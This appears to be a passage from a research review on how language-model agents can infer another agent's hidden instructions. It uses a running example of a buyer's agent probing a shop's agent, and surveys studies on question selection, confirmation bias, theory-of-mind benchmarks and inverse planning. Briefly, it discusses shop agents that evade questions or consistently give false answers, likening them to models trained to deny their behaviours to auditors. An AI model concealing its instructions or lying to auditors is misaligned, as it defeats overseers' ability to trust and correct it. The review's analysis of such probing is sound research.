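Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models had considered before choosing one. The models picked the most informative of these in only 19% to 36% of turns, depending on the model and on whether it saw the list. However, the researchers measured how much information each question would have gained given the true answer, so the comparison penalises models for failing to make lucky guesses. For Qwen3 30B with the list in view, the best question considered averaged 1.40 bits, which is above the maximum expected gain of 1 bit for a yes/no question.

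Larger models have the same trouble turning answers into a conclusion. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, 2026) had models play twenty questions about common animals, places, foods and objects, without showing them a list of possible items. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B identified 17% of the items, GPT-5 mini 42%, and Gemini 3 Flash 48%. The quality of their questions differed much less. On average, a question from gpt-oss-20B could be expected to remove 16% of the remaining uncertainty, and one from Gemini 3 Flash 18%.

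Huang and colleagues tested how well models draw conclusions, separately from how well they ask questions, by giving different models the same finished dialogues and having each name the item. Stronger models did better. The questions also fell short, because early ones eliminated most candidates but later ones often failed to separate the similar items that were left. The buyer's agent could easily have the same problem, knowing that the shop restricts discounts but not whether it refuses them or only delays them.

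Drawing the right conclusion from a set of answers requires Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate the rule when they update their beliefs without reasoning, but that recent reasoning models can apply it exactly over more than ten observations. Models that can run code could also approximate cases that have no exact solution. However, these tests used invented proteins, and the researchers supplied the starting probabilities and the rules linking each protein to its measurements. A prober in the shop would have to estimate its own starting probabilities and rules.

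### Knowing when to stop

Huang and colleagues' main experiments test whether a model can identify how much information it still needs. In the logic problems, a model must use rules and facts about a person called Alice to determine whether another statement about her is true. The researchers withhold a known number of necessary facts, and the model can request one fact per turn.

Models almost always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as too high. When they had to list the smallest set of facts that would settle the matter, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two missing facts, or 20% with three.

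In the interactive version, models were told that the initial facts were insufficient and that they must ask before answering, but many still stopped asking too early. With three missing facts, GPT-5 asked for enough information in 96% of problems and took 4.7 turns on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for enough in only 38% and took 3.2 turns, yet it answered 70% correctly because a true-or-false question is easy to guess. Scoring only the final answers would have missed most of this failure.

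When the models had to predict the final state of a gene network in problems with four missing values, Gemini gathered enough information 91% of the time and GPT-5 only 63%, so Gemini was not worse at asking questions in general. In the logic problems, a poor first question did little harm if the model kept looking. Models that asked for a relevant fact on the second turn did nearly as well as those that asked for one on the first.

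### Testing a favourite guess

Suppose the buyer's agent suspects that the shop refuses discounts on bicycles. It asks for discounts on several bicycles, and the shop's agent refuses each time. Each refusal seems to support the guess, but the real instruction may be to refuse discounts on everything. Asking for a discount on a helmet would help distinguish the two, but the buyer's agent has no reason to do so if it only looks for cases that fit its guess.

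Psychologists call this habit confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether these followed the rule. The rule was "any three increasing numbers", but people tended to think of something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and then propose triples that fitted it, like 8, 10, 12. Only six got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

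*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models and a wider range of rules. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple followed the rule. The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for eleven setups in total. In every setup, the model proposed fewer triples that contradicted its guess than triples that fitted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3 8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and setups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

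Reasoning improved success but did not reduce the bias. It raised Qwen3 32B's success from 33% to 41%, while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. Reasoning models may get better results in games like these without doing more to test whether their guesses are wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in Opposites", they told the model to take a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In "Dual-Goal", they asked it to find two rules, one for triples that follow the hidden rule and one for triples that break it, so that a triple that breaks the hidden rule becomes evidence about the second rule instead of a failure.

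The study reports that the remedies raised average success from 42% to 56%, figures that match the averages for the six setups with reasoning. In the five without reasoning, Think in Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. The reasoning models also usually wrote more per turn with the remedies, so some of their gain may come from thinking longer rather than testing better.

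The researchers also trained Qwen models on their own Think in Opposites transcripts. The trained models improved on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, even without the special prompt. Direct prompting on that puzzle still worked better.

But a question that fits one's guess is sometimes the better test. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a triple that fits the guess can also refute it when the true rule is narrower. If the prober guessed that the shop refused discounts on all bicycles, but it refused them only on racing bicycles, asking about more kinds of bicycle would expose the error. The rules in their study were generally broad, which made contradicting triples especially useful. Expected information gain covers both situations because it depends on whether the candidates predict different answers, regardless of which one the prober currently believes.

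### Preparing for the worst case

So far the candidates have been equally likely. But a shop owner who knows how buyers' agents ask questions could choose the instruction that takes them longest to find. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) treats questioning as a game in which one player picks an item to make the questioning as long as possible and the other tries to keep it short.

The paper's smallest example has three items, *Oppenheimer*, Alan Turing and *A Beautiful Mind*, and three available questions, each of which singles out a different item. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the opponent picks one of the other two items and forces a second question every time. If the questioner chooses its first question at random, the opponent can't predict which item it will single out, so any item has a one in three chance of being found at once. The expected number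 of questions falls from 2 to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or about 1.67, whatever the opponent picks.

If the questioner could ask about any group of items, there would be no need for this. Cui and colleagues prove that always splitting the items in half is then optimal when their number is a power of two. But natural questions rarely split a set of diseases or car faults exactly in half, so the method, also called Game of Thought, works with the questions a model can think of:

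1. A language model proposes three questions and works out which remaining items would get a "yes" to each.
2. It repeats this for the possible outcomes, looking three questions ahead.
3. A standard game-solving program calculates how often to choose each question so that the worst case is as short as possible. Beyond the third question, it estimates the remaining length as log2 of the number of items left.
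4. The method draws the next question at random with those frequencies, and starts again after the answer.

The main comparison was with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that also looks ahead but maximises expected information gain on the assumption that all items are equally likely. The table shows how many questions GPT-4.1 needed for the hardest item in each set. (For Game of Thought, this is an average over ten games per item.)

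| Items | Game of Thought | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Simply asking the model for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common things | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

The advantage over Uncertainty of Thoughts is only about one question, and most of the improvement over simply asking comes from looking ahead at all. The gap grew to 15–40% when some items mattered more than others, such as diseases that need urgent treatment. On the diseases, the method protected against a bad case while needing about as many questions on average as Uncertainty of Thoughts.

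In Game of Thought, the opponent only picks the item. Both players know the full list of items, and the answers must be true. A shop owner, however, can also choose what the agent says.

### Whether models ask at all

The ability to choose good questions helps only if the agent asks them. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a person who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the person's current account, causing an overdraft that a single question would have prevented.

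One study tested four open models on 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each model saw the real starting situation, a person's mistaken idea of it, the plan the person expected, and only some of the person's goals. When asked to name all the goals, no model asked a clarifying question. However, the prompt requested the answer directly and nobody was there to reply to a question, so the result shows what these models do by default rather than what they are capable of.

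Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to ask questions, and had another model that knew the goals play the person. The results were mixed. On the block problems, the share of cases in which Google's Gemma 4 26B named the complete set of goals rose from 13% to 42%, and from 11% to 47% with a differently worded prompt. On problems about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5 27B's share fell from 52% to 37%, and across all problem types it more often added goals the person didn't have.

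The model playing the person often listed the goals outright, so some of the improvement came from disclosure rather than good questions. It also sometimes gave false information, which may explain some of the losses. Even though the model often revealed the goals, the best result on any type of problem after questioning was only 47%.

### An open list and an evasive answerer

Most of these experiments set an easier task than the one a buyer's agent faces. The candidates are usually on a list, as with the 40 cities or 100 diseases, or at least belong to a familiar category. The shop's instruction could be something the buyer's agent has never considered. In that case, a question that splits the agent's list of candidates in half may reveal very little, because the true instruction isn't on the list.

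One way to cope is to let the list of candidates change. Filbry and colleagues did this in their version of twenty questions, where the answer could be any animal, by having the model remove some candidates and add others after every answer. A buyer's agent could do the same when none of its candidates predicts what the shop's agent has just said. But it couldn't know how much probability to reserve for instructions it hasn't thought of yet.

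The answerers in these studies also mostly tell the truth, and their errors aren't attempts to protect a secret. A shop's agent may dodge the question or give the same false answer every time, like the models that auditors have trained to deny their behaviours. If an agent would deny having an instruction whether or not it had one, its denial provides no information, even when a truthful answer would separate the candidates.

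An evasive reply can still be informative, though. Suppose half of all shop agents have orders to push the warranty, and the buyer's agent asks one whether it does. If every agent evades the question 90% of the time and otherwise answers truthfully, the question yields 0.1 bits. If agents without the order evade it only 30% of the time, while those with the order still evade it 90% of the time, it yields 0.51 bits, and an evasive reply raises the probability of the order from 50% to 75%. An owner who wants to hide the order therefore depends on other owners' agents being just as evasive.

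## What theory-of-mind tests show

When the shop's agent dodges a question, the buyer's agent has to consider what the other side knows and wants. Language models score well on some tests of this ability, theory of mind, so it is tempting to conclude that they can work out another agent's hidden instructions. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Models correctly answer questions about what characters in a story believe.
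2. They do so by representing the characters' mental states.
3. They use the same ability, without a reminder, when they take part in an interaction themselves.
4. The ability carries over to a target that is itself a model following instructions.

The evidence gets thinner towards the end of the list.

### Questions about what characters believe

The best-known test is the Sally-Anne story, which psychologists have given to children since the 1980s. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. A child who says "the box" is reporting where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

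Training data contain many theory-of-mind test stories, so a model could succeed from memory. Michal Kosinski therefore had an assistant write forty new ones, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but missed that the change altered the person's belief.

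*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) used conversations instead of stories. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while her friends talk about Linda's dog, a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation, then has to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is (she doesn't know), list everyone who does know, and answer yes or no to whether each person knows. All six types of question depend on who heard what. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 90 out of 100 on one of the yes/no types. But even with step-by-step reasoning, it got every type right for only 26.6% of the facts it was asked about, compared with 87.5% for graduate students. Kim and colleagues call such partial success "illusory" theory of mind.

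Requiring every answer to be right is strict. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each of the six question types correctly would get all six right only 26% of the time. But a model that had kept track of Kailey's absence should not make independent errors, because that same fact determines the answers to all six questions.

Later tests were harder still. Sclar and colleagues had a program generate stories and search for difficult ones. On these, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's to 0%, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland report in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026). They add that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the classic tests too. Newer models do much better on stories from the same generator. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini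 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answered every question about a story correctly in 77% to 84% of the false-belief cases. But Slater and colleagues did not search for the hardest stories, so some of the improvement comes from easier material.

### What happens inside the model

A correct answer about Sally could come from a representation of her belief or from something simpler. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that looked for evidence inside two fairly small models. Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could separately decode what the protagonist believed and what was actually true, so the models had both pieces of information available.

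A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it finds. To test this, Sahin and colleagues copied the output of a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) from one prompt into the same model's processing of another, and measured how the answer changed. In Qwen2.5 14B, one group of heads indicates whether Sally's belief differs from the current state of the world, and a group in later layers then retrieves the matching answer.

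The heads that detect the difference also detected it when the question was about a photograph taken before an object moved, and in Python code where a copy of a list keeps its old values after somebody edits the original, so they are not specific to beliefs. When Sahin and colleagues added the signal measured on photographs to the model's processing of belief stories, it shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

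This supports a modest version of the second premise. The model represents that someone's beliefs are out of date, and its answer depends on that representation, but the same mechanism would work equally well for an outdated photograph. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that the tests mostly measure reading and keeping track of events. They had a language model translate each story into formal actions such as "move" and "tell", ran the actions through a program that tracks their consequences, and gave the resulting record to the model along with the question. On the FANToM benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 40.5% to 79.3%, and GPT-4o's from 45.3% to about 80%. Most of the gain came from the translation, since GPT-4o reached 74.7%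 with the list of actions alone.

But the program's record also states who has heard each remark. FANToM's questions are about who knows what, so the record nearly contains the answers. The experiment does show that models go wrong in tracking who was present for what, but it is less convincing as evidence that this tracking is something other than theory of mind.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an agent can predict another perfectly without any explicit model of the other's mind, for instance by relying on something that always varies with what the other agent actually considers. They argue that how the agent does this makes no practical difference as long as it predicts and adapts well.

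This reply is mostly right for a buyer's agent, which has to get a good deal but doesn't need a correct account of the shop agent's mind. The reply is weaker when conditions change, because a prober that relies on the bicycle's colour will then make mistakes. The argument therefore works without the second premise only if models predict and adapt well in unfamiliar situations.

### Predicting well and playing badly

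Riemer and colleagues proposed the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind because tests for people take it for granted that the two go together. They score prediction, the literal kind, by the distance between predicted and actual actions, which in their experiments is simply the share of wrong predictions. They score adaptation, the functional kind, by regret:

regret over T rounds = the sum of (r*_t − r_t) for t = 1 to T

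Here r_t is the agent's reward in round t, and r*_t is what it would have earned with the best response to that opponent.

Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response wins every round and random play averages zero, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The last column of the table shows the regret each player would have had if it had always played the best reply to its prediction of the opponent's move.

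| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but still played almost at random. Random play is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, so no opponent can exploit it, but it misses the chance to beat someone who has played rock fifty times in a row. The prediction scores are less impressive than they look, because continuing a run of rocks takes no insight into the opponent's mind, and the simple program that only counted past moves predicted best of all.

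Stating the opponent's next move in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem. Llama 3 70B, a newer model, still had a regret of 0.24 per round, and 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward. The simple program, which started with no knowledge of the opponent or the payoffs, did better than Llama did with either prompt.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distill, the only model in the table trained to reason before answering, played very well but predicted poorly. Its prediction score may partly reflect how the researchers asked for predictions, since Mixtral's score fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when they posed the prediction as a question to answer instead of a text to continue. DeepSeek-R1 Distill played well against a fixed opponent, but not always against opponents that react to the player's last move. Its regret against these opponents rose to 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors, where it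 predicted only 38.6% of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of moves but still had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. It did better than the program in a third game, where players try to coordinate on one of two options. A shop's agent also reacts to what the buyer's agent does, so these results are more relevant than the ones against a fixed opponent.

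### Coordinating in a household

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated household, mostly in teams of two or three agents. Each agent could enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. It also got private notes about its own restrictions or about an object the team needed, and had to work out who else needed to know. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. They also checked that agents could complete each task when everyone saw all the notes, so a failure shouldn't come from trouble with doors and cupboards.

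On the hard tasks, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, completed any task in all three attempts, but they passed the questions about their partners' knowledge 45.0% of the time on average. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as a sharp gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them.

The gap on those tasks is real but smaller than it seems, because the two figures use different standards. The models completed about 5% of the hard tasks in single attempts, and answered the questions correctly on about 16% when they had to pass all three times. The researchers also generated the hard tasks from a set of examples, 90% of which current models had failed, so a low completion rate is partly by design.

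On the standard tasks, for which 80% of the examples were failures, there was no average gap: the models completed about 19% of the tasks and passed the questions about 19% of the time. The two Gemini models completed 39% and 43% of the tasks but passed the questions 27.5% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 completed 12.5% of the tasks and passed the questions 34% of the time. EnactToM therefore shows that a model can be better at acting than at answering questions, or worse, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

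The way the agents failed is more informative about hidden instructions than the totals are. Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. One agent sent the name of the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. Another kept asking a partner to act in a room that was off limits under the partner's private notes. This second agent failed to allow for a hidden instruction that its partner had no reason to conceal.

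### Planting a belief

The best evidence for the third premise comes from Slater and colleagues, who reversed the Sally-Anne test. The model gets a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, such as Liam thinking Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It then moves people and objects between rooms so that each character sees or misses the events needed to produce those beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. On tasks that involved a false belief, the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 47.5% of the time.

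The human baseline was modest. The researchers recruited 40 people online, paid them about £9 an hour, and had them use a click-and-drag display instead of text. On the false-belief tasks, their results did not differ significantly from Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Even so, a model that only matched words could hardly plan several steps that depend on who sees what, so GPT-5's 80% is strong evidence that it can use others' beliefs to plan its actions.

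Each task also had a question-and-answer version, which makes it possible to check whether answering correctly predicts acting successfully. Correct answers barely predicted success for GPT-5, which planted the beliefs in 82% of the false-belief tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those it had answered incorrectly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. A high score on story questions is therefore a poor guide to what a strong model can do, even when the model does well at both answering and acting.

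Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was less consistent than people across five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. This is weak evidence of a difference, because each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, few enough that chance alone could produce about as much variation as GPT-5 showed.

Much of the contrast with EnactToM probably comes from what the model has to notice for itself. In the belief-planting test, the instructions list the beliefs that matter, and the characters go wherever the model sends them. In EnactToM, nobody tells an agent that its partner is missing a fact. The third premise requires models to use the ability without a reminder, so GPT-5's result doesn't fully establish that premise.

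### Whether better test scores help

If the tests measured something that models use in conversation, raising a model's score should improve its conversations. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, using four methods known to raise test scores. Two are prompts that tell the model to consider the other person's perspective or what may happen next. The other two are further training on theory-of-mind stories, with worked examples or with rewards. They applied these methods to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, but could not use the reward method on GPT-4o.

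None of the methods brought a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, code or documents, and one version of Llama got significantly worse at physics. But several methods helped in counselling and emotional support. The largest overall gain on one counselling test was 0.21 points, on scores of around 7.5. The two training methods, however, significantly lowered Llama's scores for safety and ethics. Gong and colleagues then had 100 people chat with the models and rank their replies, and concluded that the gains were often too small for users to notice.

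The lack of improvement on physics problems is not very surprising, because a user who wants help with physics hides little that matters to the answer. Negotiation would have been a better test here, because a correct guess about the other side is worth money. The study does show that a gain on story questions may not carry over to other tasks.

### When the other party is a model

A model that is good at inferring what people think might still be wrong about what another model thinks. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) studies models that play with and against each other in a board game about secret codes.

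An encoder and a decoder form a team against an interceptor. The team shares four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, the encoder draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The decoder and the interceptor each guess the code, and then everyone sees it. The interceptor never sees the keywords, but after a few turns it knows that "lightning" and "Zeus" both stood for 3, and it can guess that the next hint about storms will too. The team loses when the decoder has guessed wrong twice or the interceptor has guessed right twice, and wins if neither happens within eight turns. A good encoder therefore has to consider what each of the other two players knows.

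Lupu and colleagues compared language models with simple players that use word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. These players choose hints close to the keyword without reasoning about anyone else. Against Llama 3.1 70B as interceptor, teams of two simple players lasted 5.2 to 5.6 turns on average, while teams of language models lasted 3.8 to 4.4. However, the simple players benefited from associating words in much the same way as their partners. They lost all ten games in which they had to decode hints written by people.

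People did better than the models at working together. In ten games against Llama 3.1 70B, human pairs won 40%. When Lupu and colleagues replayed these games with a model in place of the human decoder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% and GPT-4o won 3%.

The interceptor's role is the closest to inferring a hidden instruction, because the interceptor has to work out secret keywords from public behaviour. The language models did best in this role. In replays of the ten human games, DeepSeek-R1 made 15 successful interceptions of a possible 20 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 14, while the word-embedding players made 8 and 9. No person played as interceptor, so there is no human score for comparison.

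### Did newer models get worse?

Lupu and colleagues claim in the Decrypto study that newer reasoning models have less theory of mind than older models, based on tasks adapted from tests for children. In one of the original tests, a child opens a box of Smarties, finds pencils, and has to say what they had expected to find or what another child would expect. In the Decrypto version, the interceptor guesses the keywords and then learns the real ones. It then has to say what it believed the keywords were before it learned them, and what a second interceptor who hasn't seen them would believe.

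Most models passed when any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct. The older Llama 3.1 70B was slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. When the answer had to match the model's own earlier guess, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time, though it isn't clear that people would do well at this either.

In another task, the encoder had to predict the interceptor's guess. All the models except Llama predicted on nearly every turn that the interceptor would guess the true code, but it did so only about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues conclude that the models didn't account for the fact that the interceptor can't see the keywords.

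That measure may be unfair to the newer models. If the interceptor is more likely to guess the true code than any other single code, then the true code is the best prediction, even if the interceptor misses it half the time. A model that always predicted the true code would be right on about 52% of turns, and Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models'. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of a mistake. The newer models expected the interceptor to succeed even on the first turn, when it has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. So the newer models of early 2025 made basic errors about what another player knows, but the study does not clearly show that they were worse than Llama.

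### Partners with a role in their prompt

Unlike Decrypto and the household, the test in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) gives the players different characters, by assigning each of two models a profession in its prompt. Both models see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. In an invented example, a chef and a botanist might see "oven", "petal", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "herb" is the natural choice, because it relates to both. If only the chef knows the other's profession, the chef should choose "petal", since the botanist has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows anything about the other, both should ignore their professions and choose "time".

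Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the 13 smaller models did so in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. Usually the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

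This is the most direct evidence here for the fourth premise, and one strong model's results are encouraging. But the prompt either states the partner's profession or says it is unknown, so players never have to infer it. Both players also appear to have been copies of the same model, so a player could do well by working out what it would choose itself. That would help much less against a shop's agent built on a different model.

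### Beliefs and aims

Most of these tests measure how well a model infers what somebody knows or believes. A hidden instruction is more like a goal, and models can be good at inferring beliefs but poor at inferring goals. MMToM-QA, one of the tests Yi and colleagues used, has questions of both kinds about people moving around a home. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93.3% of the belief questions correctly but only 51.5% of the goal questions. For GPT-4o, the figures were 85.3% and 43.5%.

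When the models also had the program's record of events, their scores on the goal questions rose to 89.0% and 85.7%, so much of the difficulty was in following a long series of actions. A short conversation with a shop's agent would be easier to follow. But an agent with a secret aim may be trying to mislead, unlike somebody who opens the fridge for a snack.

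## Inferring goals and strategies from actions

Somebody who watches the shop's agent serve a few customers can try to reason back from what it does to what it wants. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions serve it, while an inverse planner starts with the actions and asks which goal would have led to them. The method has four steps:

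1. List the candidate goals.
2. For each candidate, predict what an agent with that goal would do in the current situation.
3. Compare the predictions with what the agent did.
4. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the candidates that predicted the action, then return to step 2 for the next action.

The first two steps used to require a lot of manual work. In Ying and colleagues' 2023 grid world, the language model only rated the spoken instruction. Several later systems have the language model do most of that manual work.

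### A walk to lunch

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o observe an agent looking for lunch. The agent starts in a room where the only restaurant it can see is a Chinese one, which is open. It walks through a second room into a third, sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat at the Chinese one. A Mexican restaurant is also open. Judging by the final meal alone, an observer would wrongly conclude that the agent likes Chinese food best. But an agent with that preference would be unlikely to walk away from an open Chinese restaurant, so this one probably prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican.

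GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, each starting with a probability of 5%. At every step, the model estimated how likely each possible move would be under each hypothesis. An ordinary program then updated the probabilities using Bayes' rule. By the end, the correct hypothesis had a probability of 48.4%.

When GPT-4o was given the same list and walk but had to state the probabilities directly, it assigned the correct hypothesis only 1.2%, less than the hypothesis's starting probability. Telling it to think step by step raised this to 11.9%. In a second version of the walk, the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway. The full method then correctly assigned the same hypothesis only 0.3%.

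Most of the gain seems to come from considering each hypothesis separately, at least for a strong model. Gelpí and colleagues repeated the test with seven models and ten walks, and compared the results with an exact calculation. GPT-4o did equally well whether it or the program applied Bayes' rule, but the smaller models Mixtral and Gemma 2 did significantly better with the program. When asked directly for the probabilities, none of the models gave answers that correlated significantly with the exact ones.

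These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may go through the hypotheses without being told to. The approach also helped on harder material, the goal questions of MMToM-QA, which are about people searching for things in a flat. It raised GPT-4's score from 34.0% to 67.5%, while people scored 74.0%. More than half of this gain came from questions in which the person finds out partway through that an object isn't where they thought. GPT-4 alone got only 2.7% of those right, so low a score that something in the questions must have misled it systematically. On questions where the person still held a false belief, the method added only four percentage points.

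*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) suggests that inferring a partner's goal can also make cooperation faster. In the study, a person and a robot build a structure out of coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the robot starts with four equally likely candidates for the person's picture. For each candidate, GPT-5.4 nano predicts what the person would do and judges how well the prediction matches what they did. Teams finished in 5.2 moves on average with this step, compared with 6.4 when the robot used the same planner without estimating the person's goal. Only five people took part, so the difference could easily be chance.

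### Goals that nobody has listed

The restaurants and the robot's four pictures are short lists of possibilities, while a shop owner can write any instruction. Language models can help here because they can propose candidate instructions themselves and predict actions nobody has listed.

In their last experiment, Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the tastes of a coworker, Alice, played by another model. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about her tastes and, for each of four scenes, six things she might do. Her actual choice might not be among the six, so a program measured how close in meaning it was to each of them and weighted the evidence by that similarity.

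Alice liked Thai and Indian food, among other things, but in three of the four scenes she ate something else because of what was available or because she was ill. The method gave these two tastes a combined probability of 37%. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave them 5% and gave a taste for plain or comfort food 62%. It had treated choices forced by circumstances as evidence of Alice's taste. Similarly, a shop's agent reveals nothing about its instructions when it recommends the only bicycle in stock. The experiment is only an illustration, because it used one scenario and one simulated person.

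Goals can also change during a conversation. A customer may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and then add that it mustn't contain dairy. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let the list of candidates change with it. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and drops those that no longer fit. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs and picks the one that the conversation makes more likely. A program counts the results, giving two points for a win and one to each side when both seem equally likely. It estimates the strength of a set as

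wins / (wins + losses)

and passes the strongest sets to the part of the system that acts. Ma and colleagues found that agents with this explicit list matched users' wishes better than agents that simply reread the conversation, in shopping, household and coding tasks. The users had no reason to mislead the agent, however, and the estimate is a ranking rather than a true probability. A set of goals that beats nine poor rivals will look strong even if the real goal isn't on the list.

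### Writing the other agent as a program

An observer may be able to predict an agent's actions without inferring its goal. For example, knowing that people wait for the green light and then walk is enough to predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing. Jha, Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model write short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour (*Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, 2025). These runnable programs replace the predictions in step 2.

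The ROTE method assigns a high probability, 1 − ε, to the action that a program predicts and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, a program that predicts the observed action gives it a probability of 0.9, and one that predicts a different action gives it 0.02, so a single observation favours the first program by 45 to 1. ROTE multiplies these probabilities over all observations, prefers shorter programs, and combines the predictions of the most probable programs.

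Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and in a simulated household. It was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included inverse planning over beliefs and goals, and asking a language model for the next action. Overall, ROTE predicted people's next moves in the grid world about as well as other people did, but people were better at recognising some purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

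The household test is closer to the shop because the agents were language models given tasks in words, such as cleaning all the toys in the bedroom. ROTE predicted their next action significantly better than the other methods. But it chose among only 19 kinds of action and made one prediction per task, near the end. Its advantage also depended on letting the programs take any form. When the researchers required each program to be a strict set of states with rules for moving between them, accuracy fell significantly in the household but not for the scripted agents in the grid world.

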